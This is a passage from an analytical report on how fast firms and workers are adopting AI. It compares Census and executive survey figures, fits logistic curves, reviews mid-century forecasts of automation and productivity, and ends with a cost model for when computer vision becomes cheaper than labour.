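Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added questions about which business functions used AI and what they used it for. Bonney and colleagues analysed the results and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. Of these firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. They used it most often in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services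 and finance used AI.

The same researchers separately found that workers used AI for some of their tasks in 23% of firms. Since only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, at least one firm in 20 had workers using AI but did not report it in any business function. Other firms used AI in a business function but had no workers using it for their tasks. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% named writing or editing as a use, about half named searching for information, and 47% named document analysis. Tabarrok gives 13% for coding.

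Firms mostly use AI to help people with work they already do. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of users relied on it only for this, and 91% at least partly for this. Tabarrok reports from the same survey that 44% of AI-using firms said AI had enhanced an employee's existing work, and 10% that it had taken over a task. The 44% is probably lower because many users noticed no effect on tasks and the 66% excludes them. Among firms where AI took over tasks, 71% said it took over only a small number, while 7.1% said a large number, up from 2.4% two years earlier.

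When asked how AI had affected their total employment over six months, only 2.0% of firms reported a decrease, while 2.3% reported an increase and 95.7% no change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links job cuts to using AI in more business functions and spending more on changing operations. Workers' own use of AI had no significant link to cuts once the analysis accounted for those two factors. Firms with wider use also performed better commercially, but this doesn't show that AI caused their success, because successful firms can more easily afford to experiment.

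Tabarrok's most important figure for the long run is that 64% of adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI. Another 15% trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. Most adopters are thus like the mill owners who connected an electric motor to their old line shaft and left the rest of the mill unchanged. If the history of electricity is a guide, we should not yet expect large effects on productivity or jobs from these firms.

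### Executives report far more use

Senior executives report much wider use of AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The most common use was text generation, at 41% of firms.

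Their results on depth of use are close to the Census Bureau's. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. More than 90% reported no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. These percentages include firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms answered "no effect", about one in six firms that use AI reported an effect on sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%. Employees at American firms expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

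In the executive survey, 78% of American firms use AI, but another count from the same winter found 18%. Much of the gap arises because the executive survey weights each firm by its number of employees. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most.

Weighting explains only part of the 60-point gap. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 points to explain.

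The wording of the survey questions probably explains some of the remainder. The St. Louis Fed compared the Census question with the European Union's business survey, which lists eight specific technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. A manager who does not think of the firm as an AI user may still say yes to speech recognition on a list. If American firms followed the European pattern, the 7% that used AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for any purpose. Half that share reported using AI when asked the broader Census question, which has no such list.

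The surveys also differ in who answers them. In the weeks before the end of 2025, 10 or 11% of Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Chief executives and finance directors should know more, but Allen suggests that they may feel pressure to report using it. Central banks recruit most of the executive panels by phone and pay nothing, partly to keep out impostors, who can account for up to 80% of paid online panels for such hard-to-reach groups. That makes the answers more trustworthy, but executives who agree to answer a central bank's regular survey may run better-organised firms than those who refuse.

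British surveys vary just as much. Yotzov and colleagues list one that found 9% of firms using AI in 2023, another in which 25% had made specific AI investments by 2024, and a third that found 49% using it in 2025. For its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published in October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had interviewers phone a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April. The interviewers also asked what share of staff used AI, how often, and what the firm spent on it. Those questions help measure how intensively firms use AI, which the main Census question does not cover. This was the second round of the research, after the department's predecessor ran the first in early 2025.

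Payment records don't rely on businesses to describe their own AI use, but they have other limitations. More than half of the businesses in data from the company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data cover only Ramp's customers, and its index misses free tools and AI built into other software.

The Census figure is probably lower than the true share of firms in which anybody uses AI. It is still the best measure of the pace of adoption, because the Bureau asked a very large sample the same question every two weeks for almost a year.

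### Workers' use and the personal computer

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used a national survey since August 2024 to ask workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. The share who do rose from 33% in that month to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). It reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 40.5% in the third, according to *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* by the consultant Eric Brown (2026). Nobody has explained the fall. It may be noise, but other surveys don't show a consistent trend either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* includes a rising series from the polling company Gallup and a falling one from another group of economists.

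In their newest paper, Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, and the share of tasks for which more than half of the relevant workers use it is below 3%. Only 12% of American workers used it every day in November 2025. The estimate that AI accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours comes from the first round of their survey, in August 2024, so it is too old to describe late 2026.

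Bick, Blandin and Deming compare the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and three years later 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981, and three years later about a quarter of American workers used a computer of any kind at work. That share did not reach half until about 1997. By this measure generative AI has spread considerably faster, but the starting dates are open to dispute. If we count from 2020, when OpenAI first let firms use GPT-3, generative AI took more than five years to reach 41%.

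Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison leaves out price and how intensively people use the technology. A typist who moved to a word processor might spend most of the day at it, whereas many people who count as AI users ask a chatbot a few questions a week. They argue that, depending on the measure, generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer did.

Their point about price explains why generative AI spread so fast, but the spread is still real, and low cost is a reason to expect it to continue. Their point about intensity is harder to answer. A fair test would need the share of working hours people spent on computers in 1984, and the familiar surveys of that period counted only users.

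### Extending the Census curve

The two Census figures from November 2025 and October 2026 are enough to fit the logistic curve, provided one assumes a ceiling. The formula for the curve can be rearranged as

ln(a / (K − a)) = r × (t − t0)

ln is the natural logarithm, a is the share of firms using AI, and K, r and t0 are the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint as before. The left side rises in a straight line over time, so two points determine r and t0.

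Suppose first that every firm will eventually use AI, so K is 100%. The left side is then ln(17.3/82.7), or −1.565, in November 2025 and ln(24.6/75.4), or −1.120, in October 2026. The dates are 0.88 years apart, so r is 0.445/0.88, or about 0.50 a year. At 90% of firms, the left side is ln(90/10), or 2.197. Reaching that level from October 2026 would take (2.197 + 1.120)/0.50, or about 6.6 years, so 90% of firms would be using AI in spring 2033.

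If only 60% of firms will ever use AI, the same two figures imply a growth rate of 0.61. Adoption then reaches 54% of firms, nine-tenths of the ceiling, at the end of 2030.

| Early October | Firms using AI if K = 100% | Firms using AI if K = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 2027 | 35% | 34% |
| 2028 | 47% | 42% |
| 2030 | 71% | 53% |
| 2033 | 92% | 59% |
| 2040 | 99.7% | 60% |

The curve is uncertain because it is based on only two survey results. If the true October figure was one percentage point lower, use would reach 90% in 2034; if it was one point higher, in 2032. Answers to the old question give some independent support for the growth rate. They show use rising from 3.7% to about 10% in roughly two years, which also gives an r of just over 0.5 if the ceiling is 100%. At that rate, use would take less than nine years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 31 years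 for electricity in American factories.

The main result would hold even if r were far off. With a ceiling of 100%, r would have to fall to about 0.17 a year, a third of its recent value, to delay 90% adoption until 2046. With a lower ceiling, adoption would level off sooner. The executives' answers support this result. In the survey's latest round, from May to July 2026, only 4% of firms on balance expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. The number of firms using AI will therefore most likely have levelled off well before the end of a 20- to 30-year forecast. It is still unclear where adoption will level off, but the two columns differ by five points in 2028, so within about two years the Census survey should start to show which ceiling is closer to the truth.

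The curve shows almost nothing about how heavily firms use AI, because a firm counts as an adopter if it has used AI just once in two weeks. The insurance office whose staff used a writing assistant for 2% of their hours already counts. The Census figure would be the same if the office stayed at 2% until 2050, raised that share to 40%, or handed all its simple claims to an unattended system.

Daily use is a slightly more useful measure. The share of American workers who use generative AI every day rose from about 9% in November 2024 to 12% a year later. With a ceiling of 100%, the same calculation puts that share at 90% in 2039. With a ceiling of 30%, it levels off in the early 2030s, with more than two-thirds of workers still not using generative AI daily. The two data points fit both curves equally well. They also don't distinguish a worker who drafts one email a day with AI from one who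 works with it for six hours.

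## What have forecasters predicted for the 2040s and 2050s?

The median economist in a survey published in March 2026 expects generative AI to assist 40% of American working hours in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. Other mid-century forecasts seem to predict far more or far less change, partly because they measure different things. Some estimate what machines will be able to do, some how much work firms will give them, and some how much more the economy will produce as a result.

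### Forecasts from around the time of GPT-3

In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated a probability of computerisation for 702 American occupations. According to Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot*, they first labelled occupations by hand, based on whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks if enough data were available. They then used a statistical classifier to estimate the probabilities from skills such as dexterity and originality.

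80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) describes an estimate that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability of at least 70%. The time horizon was vague, perhaps a decade or two, so the 47% measures exposure to automation rather than anyone's odds of losing a job.

The ranking of occupations by automation risk has held up better than the fears of job losses it raised. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* covers 21 countries over about a decade. Employment grew in every country, but by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. In the United States, employment fell in high- and moderate-risk occupations and rose in low-risk ones, according to interim results Broady presented at the Chicago Fed. But all three groups included occupations with large gains and others with large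 losses, so a risk score is a poor guide to any single occupation.

Frey and Osborne were less successful at predicting which work would be automated first. They expected the first wave to include transport, production and office support, but language models reached offices first. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, rates 75.5% of office-support tasks as exposed to generative AI, but only 20% of tasks in transport and 14.4% in production. Management, at 50%, is also far more exposed than transport or production. These ratings exclude robots that don't use generative AI, so they don't refute Frey and Osborne's prediction, but they do suggest that its order was wrong.

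The consultancy McKinsey has forecast adoption as well as exposure. Its report *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) updated a 2017 model. The model estimates when a machine will be able to do an activity, then adds time for building a product, for its cost to fall below local wages, and for it to spread at the pace of earlier technologies. The 2017 version estimated that half of the time people spent on existing work activities would be automated at some point between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. The 2023 version moved the range to 2030–2060 and the midpoint to 2045.

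Those midpoints can't be checked yet, but one of the model's inputs has already proved wrong. In 2017 the model assumed that machines would match median human understanding of language in 2027 at the earliest, and the revision six years later changed that date to 2023. The revision also raised the estimated share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate from about 50% to between 60% and 70%. Unforeseen technical progress thus moved a forecast for the 2050s by eight years. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) gave a newer McKinsey estimate of 57% for the United States alone and warned that adoption "may take decades".

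Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a small research organisation called the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a very different kind of forecast. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) as a story, one year at a time, taking the events of each year as given when he wrote the next. He expected popular but unreliable chatbots first, then hype and products that mostly didn't work. By 2025, developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering. In 2026, AI assistants would finally do "various serious economic tasks", the stock market would boom and chips would run short, but world economic growth would not have accelerated.

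Much of this happened. The emphasis on longer running time was an unusually specific prediction, and American growth, at about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, shows no break with the past. Kokotajlo also got some things clearly wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players in 2022. He thought self-driving cars would still seem remote in 2023, when driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. He also predicted that the internet would split into four territories with separate censorship regimes, which has not happened in anything like that form. One good forecast is weak evidence that the same person's next forecast will be accurate. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change than the economists in the 2026 survey do.

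### The 2026 survey and its three scenarios

Most forecasts of AI's effects combine a guess about the technology with a guess about its use. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions, and the experts received $100 an hour.

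The respondents first estimated the chances of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good PhD student, does half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. Laboratories that run themselves make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
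- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all the work of paralegals, clerks and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents were told that the scenarios described capability, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integration could delay use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher chance, 45%.

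Respondents then forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, once under each scenario and once without assuming any of them. The last forecast, which Karger and colleagues call unconditional, gives a respondent's overall view.

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to account for this made little difference to the main results.

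### Working hours assisted by generative AI

One of the questions, about the percentage of American working hours that generative AI would assist, comes close to a forecast of intensity. The table gives the median economist's answers, starting from an estimate of 3.35% for 2024.

| Assumption about AI in 2030 | Hours assisted in 2030 | Hours assisted in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unconditional) | 10.1% | 40.0% |
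| Slow progress | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Moderate progress | 12.9% | 44.7% |
| Rapid progress | 24.2% | 62.0% |

The unconditional forecasts imply that AI adoption will slow surprisingly early. If AI could eventually assist every hour, the logistic curve would have a ceiling of 100%. Its growth rate would then be about 0.20 a year as the share of hours assisted rises from 3.35% to 10.1%, but only 0.09 as the share rises from 10.1% to 40%. The second rate is slower than the 0.14 at which electric motors spread through American factories. If the rate stayed at 0.20, AI would assist 85% of hours in 2050.

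A lower ceiling would also explain the three figures, which all lie on a logistic curve with a growth rate of about 0.22 and a ceiling near 42%. On that curve, generative AI has almost finished spreading through working hours by 2050, and more than half of all hours never involve it. We can't tell from the survey whether the climb is slow or the ceiling is low, and because each figure is a median across respondents, individual economists may not expect either curve. The difference matters for planning beyond 2050, because under the slow climb most of the change would come after that date.

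The slow scenario is the closest of the three to a future of narrow AI, because AI in it remains an assistant. Its 25% estimate still doesn't fit such a future well, because the assistant is a generalist that handles both literature reviews and groceries. The question also leaves out non-generative systems, such as software that scores card payments for fraud, which might spread widely without raising the 25%.

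A more serious problem is that the scenarios stop in 2030. An economist who assumed slow progress until then could still expect much better AI by 2040 and raise the forecast for 2050. If generative AI stayed at the level of the slow scenario for the two decades after 2030, a figure below 25% would fit the economists' answers better.

Forecasters disagree about how much people will use AI even when they assume the same technology. Under the rapid scenario, the median superforecaster expects AI to assist 33% of work hours in 2050, compared with 62% for economists and 60% for AI experts. The superforecasters' figure is even lower than the economists' overall forecast. Some of the gap may come from the word "assisted". If AI takes over a paralegal's work entirely, those hours are no longer counted, so very capable AI could reduce the share of the remaining hours in which people use it.

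### Growth forecasts and the reasons for them

The same economists expect the American economy to grow only slightly faster than it has recently, even with AI. Their median unconditional forecast is 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4% recently. But an ageing population slows growth, and the two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are lower, at 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s.

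Even under the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 is 3.5%, compared with 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. But an extra percentage point of growth adds up over time, and the economy of 2050 is 25% larger under the rapid forecast than under the unconditional one. The economists also expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million people, to AI.

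In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which each took decades to affect measured productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, adds that some expected little gain in sectors where human labour is the bottleneck. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and firms take time to fit new tools into their work. Economists also cited reasons that had little to do with AI, such as trade wars, climate change and falling immigration. A forecast of 2.5% growth may therefore combine a sizeable boost from AI with a sizeable drag from other causes.

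The historical comparisons are reasonable, and Narayanan and Kapoor also make them. But respondents to the survey saw charts of past growth beside the boxes where they entered their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the answers closer to past trends.

The forecasts for particular kinds of work are also hard to reconcile with the exposure scores. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the blue-collar share of the labour force to fall from 13% to 8% by 2050 and the white-collar share to stay at about 20%, even though language models are most useful in office work. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and found no relationship. Either the economists know something about demand for office work that task ratings don't capture, or they were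 thinking of earlier waves of automation, which affected factories most.

### Disagreement about the economy or about AI?

Two economists who give different forecasts for 2050 may expect different technology, or they may expect the same technology to have different effects. To see which matters more, Karger and colleagues divided up the variance of the forecasts. The starting point is a standard identity:

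Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is an outcome such as GDP growth, S is the scenario, E is an average and Var is variance. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. Each term splits further into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement among them.

Most of the uncertainty in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Individual uncertainty about growth within a given scenario for AI progress made up 78.7% of the total, and individual uncertainty about which scenario would occur made up 4.9%. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Economists therefore disagreed far more about the effects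 of AI than about its progress.

A rough calculation shows why the last component is so small. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The rapid scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points, while the middle half of economists' unconditional forecasts spans one point, from 2% to 3%. The finding therefore depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. If they thought it would add ten points, the odds of rapid progress would matter much more.

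The conclusion is even weaker for 2050. Economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about AI in 2045, and the method counts that as disagreement about economics. The scenarios also tie software to robots, so two people who both chose "rapid" could have imagined different technologies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it minor.

A second survey gives the finding some support. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, asked a different set of experts a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and the slow scenario 25%, compared with 40%. Although the panel's economists were more confident in the technology, their growth forecasts barely differed from those in the main survey. For 2030 under rapid progress, their median forecast was 3.0%, compared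 with 3.3%.

### Projections built from tasks

Economists have also calculated AI's effect from data on tasks. "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, contains the best-known sceptical projection, that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity. The OECD projected an extra 0.4 to 1.3 points a year of labour productivity growth over ten years in highly exposed countries. Arnon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, projected that AI would raise total factor productivity by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. These are total gains, and the 1.5% by 2035 amounts to about 0.15 points a year.

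Acemoglu and Arnon use the same formula:

long-run rise in productivity = E × P × C × L

E is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, and P is the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate. C is the proportion of labour costs saved on an automated task, and L is labour's share of the income from that task. To get the effect in a given year, Arnon multiplies the result by the share of profitable automation that firms have carried out by then.

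The table shows three cases. It assumes L is 55%, roughly labour's share of the whole American economy. The first column combines Acemoglu's exposure with Arnon's starting cost saving. The other two use Arnon's figures for today and for the coming decades.

| Step | Acemoglu's exposure | Arnon, today | Arnon, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP exposed (E) | 20% | 40% | not given |
| Exposed tasks worth automating (P) | 23% | 23% | not given |
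| GDP affected (E × P) | 4.6% | 9.2% | 15% |
| Labour costs saved (C) | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Labour's share (L) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Rise in productivity | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

The first result equals 0.06 points a year over ten years, close to Acemoglu's published figure. The last result lies between Arnon's projections for 2055 and 2075. It is five times the first because exposure doubles, the affected share of GDP grows by a further 63% as exposed industries expand and more automation becomes profitable, and the saving per task rises by 60%.

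The doubling of exposure comes from Arnon and Acemoglu reading the same data differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do, and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle category contains tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took its score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50% of the task, and excluded the whole category because he counted only tasks above 50%. Arnon included it with a weight of 70%. The original definition supports Arnon's reading, so Acemoglu's estimate of exposure is probably too low even by his own threshold.

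The other inputs are less reliable. The 23% comes from a computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues, but both projections apply it to tasks that mostly involve language. The 25% saving is an average of experimental results ranging from 8% to 56%. The results include faster programming and more productive customer service, but one is an increase in how often jobseekers were hired after software improved their CVs, which isn't a saving in labour costs.

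Arnon bases the forecast's timing on how earlier technologies, such as the commercial web and cloud computing, spread. The forecast projects that AI's contribution to annual growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032, then shrink as firms run out of profitable tasks to automate. About 0.04 points will remain by mid-century because industries that use AI heavily tend to have faster productivity growth and will have become a larger part of the economy.

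The surveyed economists expect a longer boom, with total factor productivity growing by 1.5% a year in the late 2040s. That is 0.4 percentage points more than the US Congressional Budget Office projects for about the same period. Their forecast of AI-assisted hours also suggests a longer boom. If AI assisted 40% of hours and saved 25% of the labour cost in each, the formula would give a gain of 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.55, or 5.5%, nearly twice Arnon's figure for 2055.

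Part of the gap between these projections and the OECD's arises because these measure total factor productivity and the OECD's measure labour productivity. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so in the long run a 1% gain in total factor productivity can raise it by about 1.8% (1/0.55). Arnon's 0.15 points a year would then become 0.27, still below the OECD's range.

Assumptions about adoption probably account for much of the rest. In 2024, OECD economists estimated that total factor productivity would gain 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or 2.5% to 6% over a decade. Given Arnon's figures for current exposure and savings, firms would have to automate 45% of exposed tasks within ten years to reach the low end, about twice the 23% that he considers profitable. Reaching the high end would also take larger savings or wider exposure, because automating every exposed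 task would not be enough. This is only a check on the scale of the numbers, since the OECD's model also allows for effects between industries.

All these projections leave out a lot. Arnon lists new products, new kinds of task, changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation. The effect on innovation could be the largest, because faster research would raise productivity even in industries that never use AI directly. The projections also use task ratings from the time of GPT-4, and better models would expose more tasks. But when Arnon widened the definition to include tasks that AI could do less than half of, exposure rose only to 48% of GDP and the gain by 2075 to 4.4%.

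### Human-level machines and full automation

The dates from surveys of AI researchers are much further apart than the economists' numbers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when all human labour would become automatable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the median answers as 2047 and 2116, respectively. A year earlier, the median answers to the same questions were 2060 and 2164.

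The survey's wording counts against the common interpretation, shared by Sarma and colleagues, that the 69-year gap reflects the time needed for economic deployment. In both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible and to ignore adoption. The first question asked about tasks and the second about occupations, but a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should also be able to do every occupation.

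The gap therefore exists partly because the answers depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Researchers may find it easier to imagine a machine passing a particular test than replacing a surgeon or a head teacher. Their intuition about whole jobs may even be more accurate, since jobs include work that no list of tasks records, as AT&T found with its telephone operators. Even so, the gap should not be used to estimate how long diffusion takes.

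### The main forecasts compared

| Forecast | Made in | Horizon | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Perhaps 10–20 years | US employment at high risk of computerisation | 47% |
| McKinsey, first version | 2017 | To 2070 | Date when machines do half of existing work activities | 2035–2070, midpoint about 2053 |
| *What 2026 looks like* | 2021 | 2026 | Course of AI and its effects | Useful assistants, no faster world growth |
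| McKinsey, revision | 2023 | To 2060 | Date when machines do half of existing work activities | 2030–2060, midpoint 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Open | Date when machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Open | Date when all labour is automatable | 2116 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | Added growth in total factor productivity | 0.07 points a year |
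| OECD | 2025 | 10 years | Added growth in labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 points a year |
| Arnon | 2025 | 2075 | Total gain in total factor productivity | 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2026 | 2050 | US working hours assisted by generative AI | 40% (25% slow, 44.7% moderate, 62% rapid) |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2026 | 2045–2049 | US GDP growth | 2.5% a year (3.5% under rapid progress) |

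Only McKinsey and Karger and colleagues forecast how much of people's work AI will be involved in by mid-century, and their results conflict. In McKinsey's midpoint scenario, machines do half of today's work by 2045. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expects generative AI only to assist with 40% of work hours in 2050, and an hour may count even if the worker does most of the task. Some of the difference arises because McKinsey also counts robots and older software. The difference is larger for rich countries, which McKinsey expects to automate sooner than the world as a whole.

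The economists' forecast fits the present evidence better. Automating half of all work by an early date such as 2030 would require an extraordinary jump from a few percent of hours, and most American firms that use AI have changed nothing else about how they operate. However, the consultancy's model explicitly assumes that a firm will not automate a task until the machine costs less than the worker, while the survey leaves that to each respondent's judgement. A forecast for 2050 is very sensitive to this condition. If 46% of exposed tasks were worth automating instead of 23%, every productivity gain in the formula would double.

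## When does an AI system cost a firm less than the worker it would replace?

Acemoglu and Arnon both assume that firms can profitably automate only 23% of the tasks AI could do. Svanberg, Li and colleagues calculated that share for computer vision, software that interprets images, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). They compared what a firm would pay for a vision system with what it pays people to do the same work. The share is low mainly because they assumed that every firm builds its own system, which most firms are too small to do profitably.

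### What a vision system costs

A firm rarely trains an image model from nothing. It takes a general model that already recognises common objects and trains it further on its own pictures, which engineers call fine-tuning. In the model of Svanberg and colleagues, the engineers cost the same whatever the task. Data and training cost more if the task demands higher accuracy, and running costs grow with the amount of work. The total in today's money is

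cost = B + D + T + Σ [ (M + nD) / 1.05^t + (R + nT) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t ]

B is the cost of building the system, D the cost of collecting and labelling data, and T the cost of computing for training. M and R are the yearly costs of maintaining and running the system. The firm retrains it n times a year because accuracy falls as what the camera records changes. Σ adds up the years t = 0 to 4, since the researchers expect a system to last five years. Dividing by 1.05 for each year discounts later spending, and dividing by 1.22 allows for cheaper computing.

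The study estimates that engineering alone costs $1,765,000 for six months of development and $242,840 a year for maintenance, or about $2.87 million over five years after discounting. Both figures come from a single IBM project, which built a forecasting system rather than a vision system. IBM's own engineers, at $40,000 a month each, account for more than four-fifths of the development cost, so a firm with capable staff might pay much less.

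To find out how accurate each system had to be, the researchers asked people familiar with the work how many errors a worker could make and still count as qualified. The average answer implied an accuracy of about 92%. Greater accuracy quickly becomes expensive, because in the study's formula, halving the error rate from 8% to 4% takes about 320 times as many training examples. This part of the model is shaky, because the formula is based on systems with accuracies of up to 95%, and about 40% of the tasks need more than that.

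Running the finished system costs very little. Svanberg and colleagues assume about 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work it replaces, which they consider an upper limit.

### The bakery and minimum viable scale

One example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't gone bad. A camera and a trained model could do the checking. The bakery could save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year, which is about $65,000 over the system's five-year life. The engineering would cost more than 40 times as much.

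A larger bakery would need the same engineers but could divide their cost among more bakers. The table spreads the engineering cost evenly over five years and adds $48 a year per baker for computing. It leaves out the cost of data and training.

| Bakers whose checking one system does | Yearly cost per baker | Yearly pay saved per baker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $126,000 | $2,880 |
| 50 | $12,700 | $2,880 |
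| 500 | $1,310 | $2,880 |
| 5,000 | $174 | $2,880 |

The two costs are equal at about 220 bakers. This is the minimum viable scale, the amount of work at which an AI system's average cost falls to that of the labour it would replace. If the $48,000 excludes benefits, which add about 45% to American wages, the threshold drops to about 150 bakers. In the study's "bare-bones" case, where data and computing are free and two engineers do all the work part-time, about 55 bakers would be enough, which is still far more than most bakeries employ.

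### The 23% result and how fast it could rise

Svanberg and colleagues searched a US government database of occupations and found 420 tasks that computer vision could do, 414 of which exist in American businesses outside farming. They estimated how many workers do each task in firms of each size. While 36% of jobs include at least one such task, only 8% include one that the employer could profitably automate. Vision tasks make up 1.6% of what these businesses spend on labour, and those worth automating make up 0.4%. Dividing the second figure by the first, before rounding, gives the 23%, which is a share of the pay for vision tasks rather than of all pay.

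Firm size explains most of this. The median employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost none of the visual work is worth automating. A firm of 5,000 could profitably automate less than a tenth of it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary for policymakers by members of the same team, adds that even a firm with more than a million workers would still have people do the last 15% of it.

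The estimate depends less on the IBM figures than one might expect. When the researchers varied one cost at a time, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth, the share never rose above 33%. The bare-bones case raised it to 49%. Some tasks take up so little of so few workers' time that a $1,000 system would cost more than it saved, while others would justify spending $100 million. Because the spending a task can justify varies so widely, a firm's costs have to fall by the same multiple each time to raise the share by the same number of percentage points.

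The study projects the share forward from 2022 under different rates of cost decline:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a system | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | Half of vision pay worth automating by 2026, some still not by 2042 |
| 20% | Decades until most of the work is worth automating |
| 10% | Less than half worth automating in 2042 |

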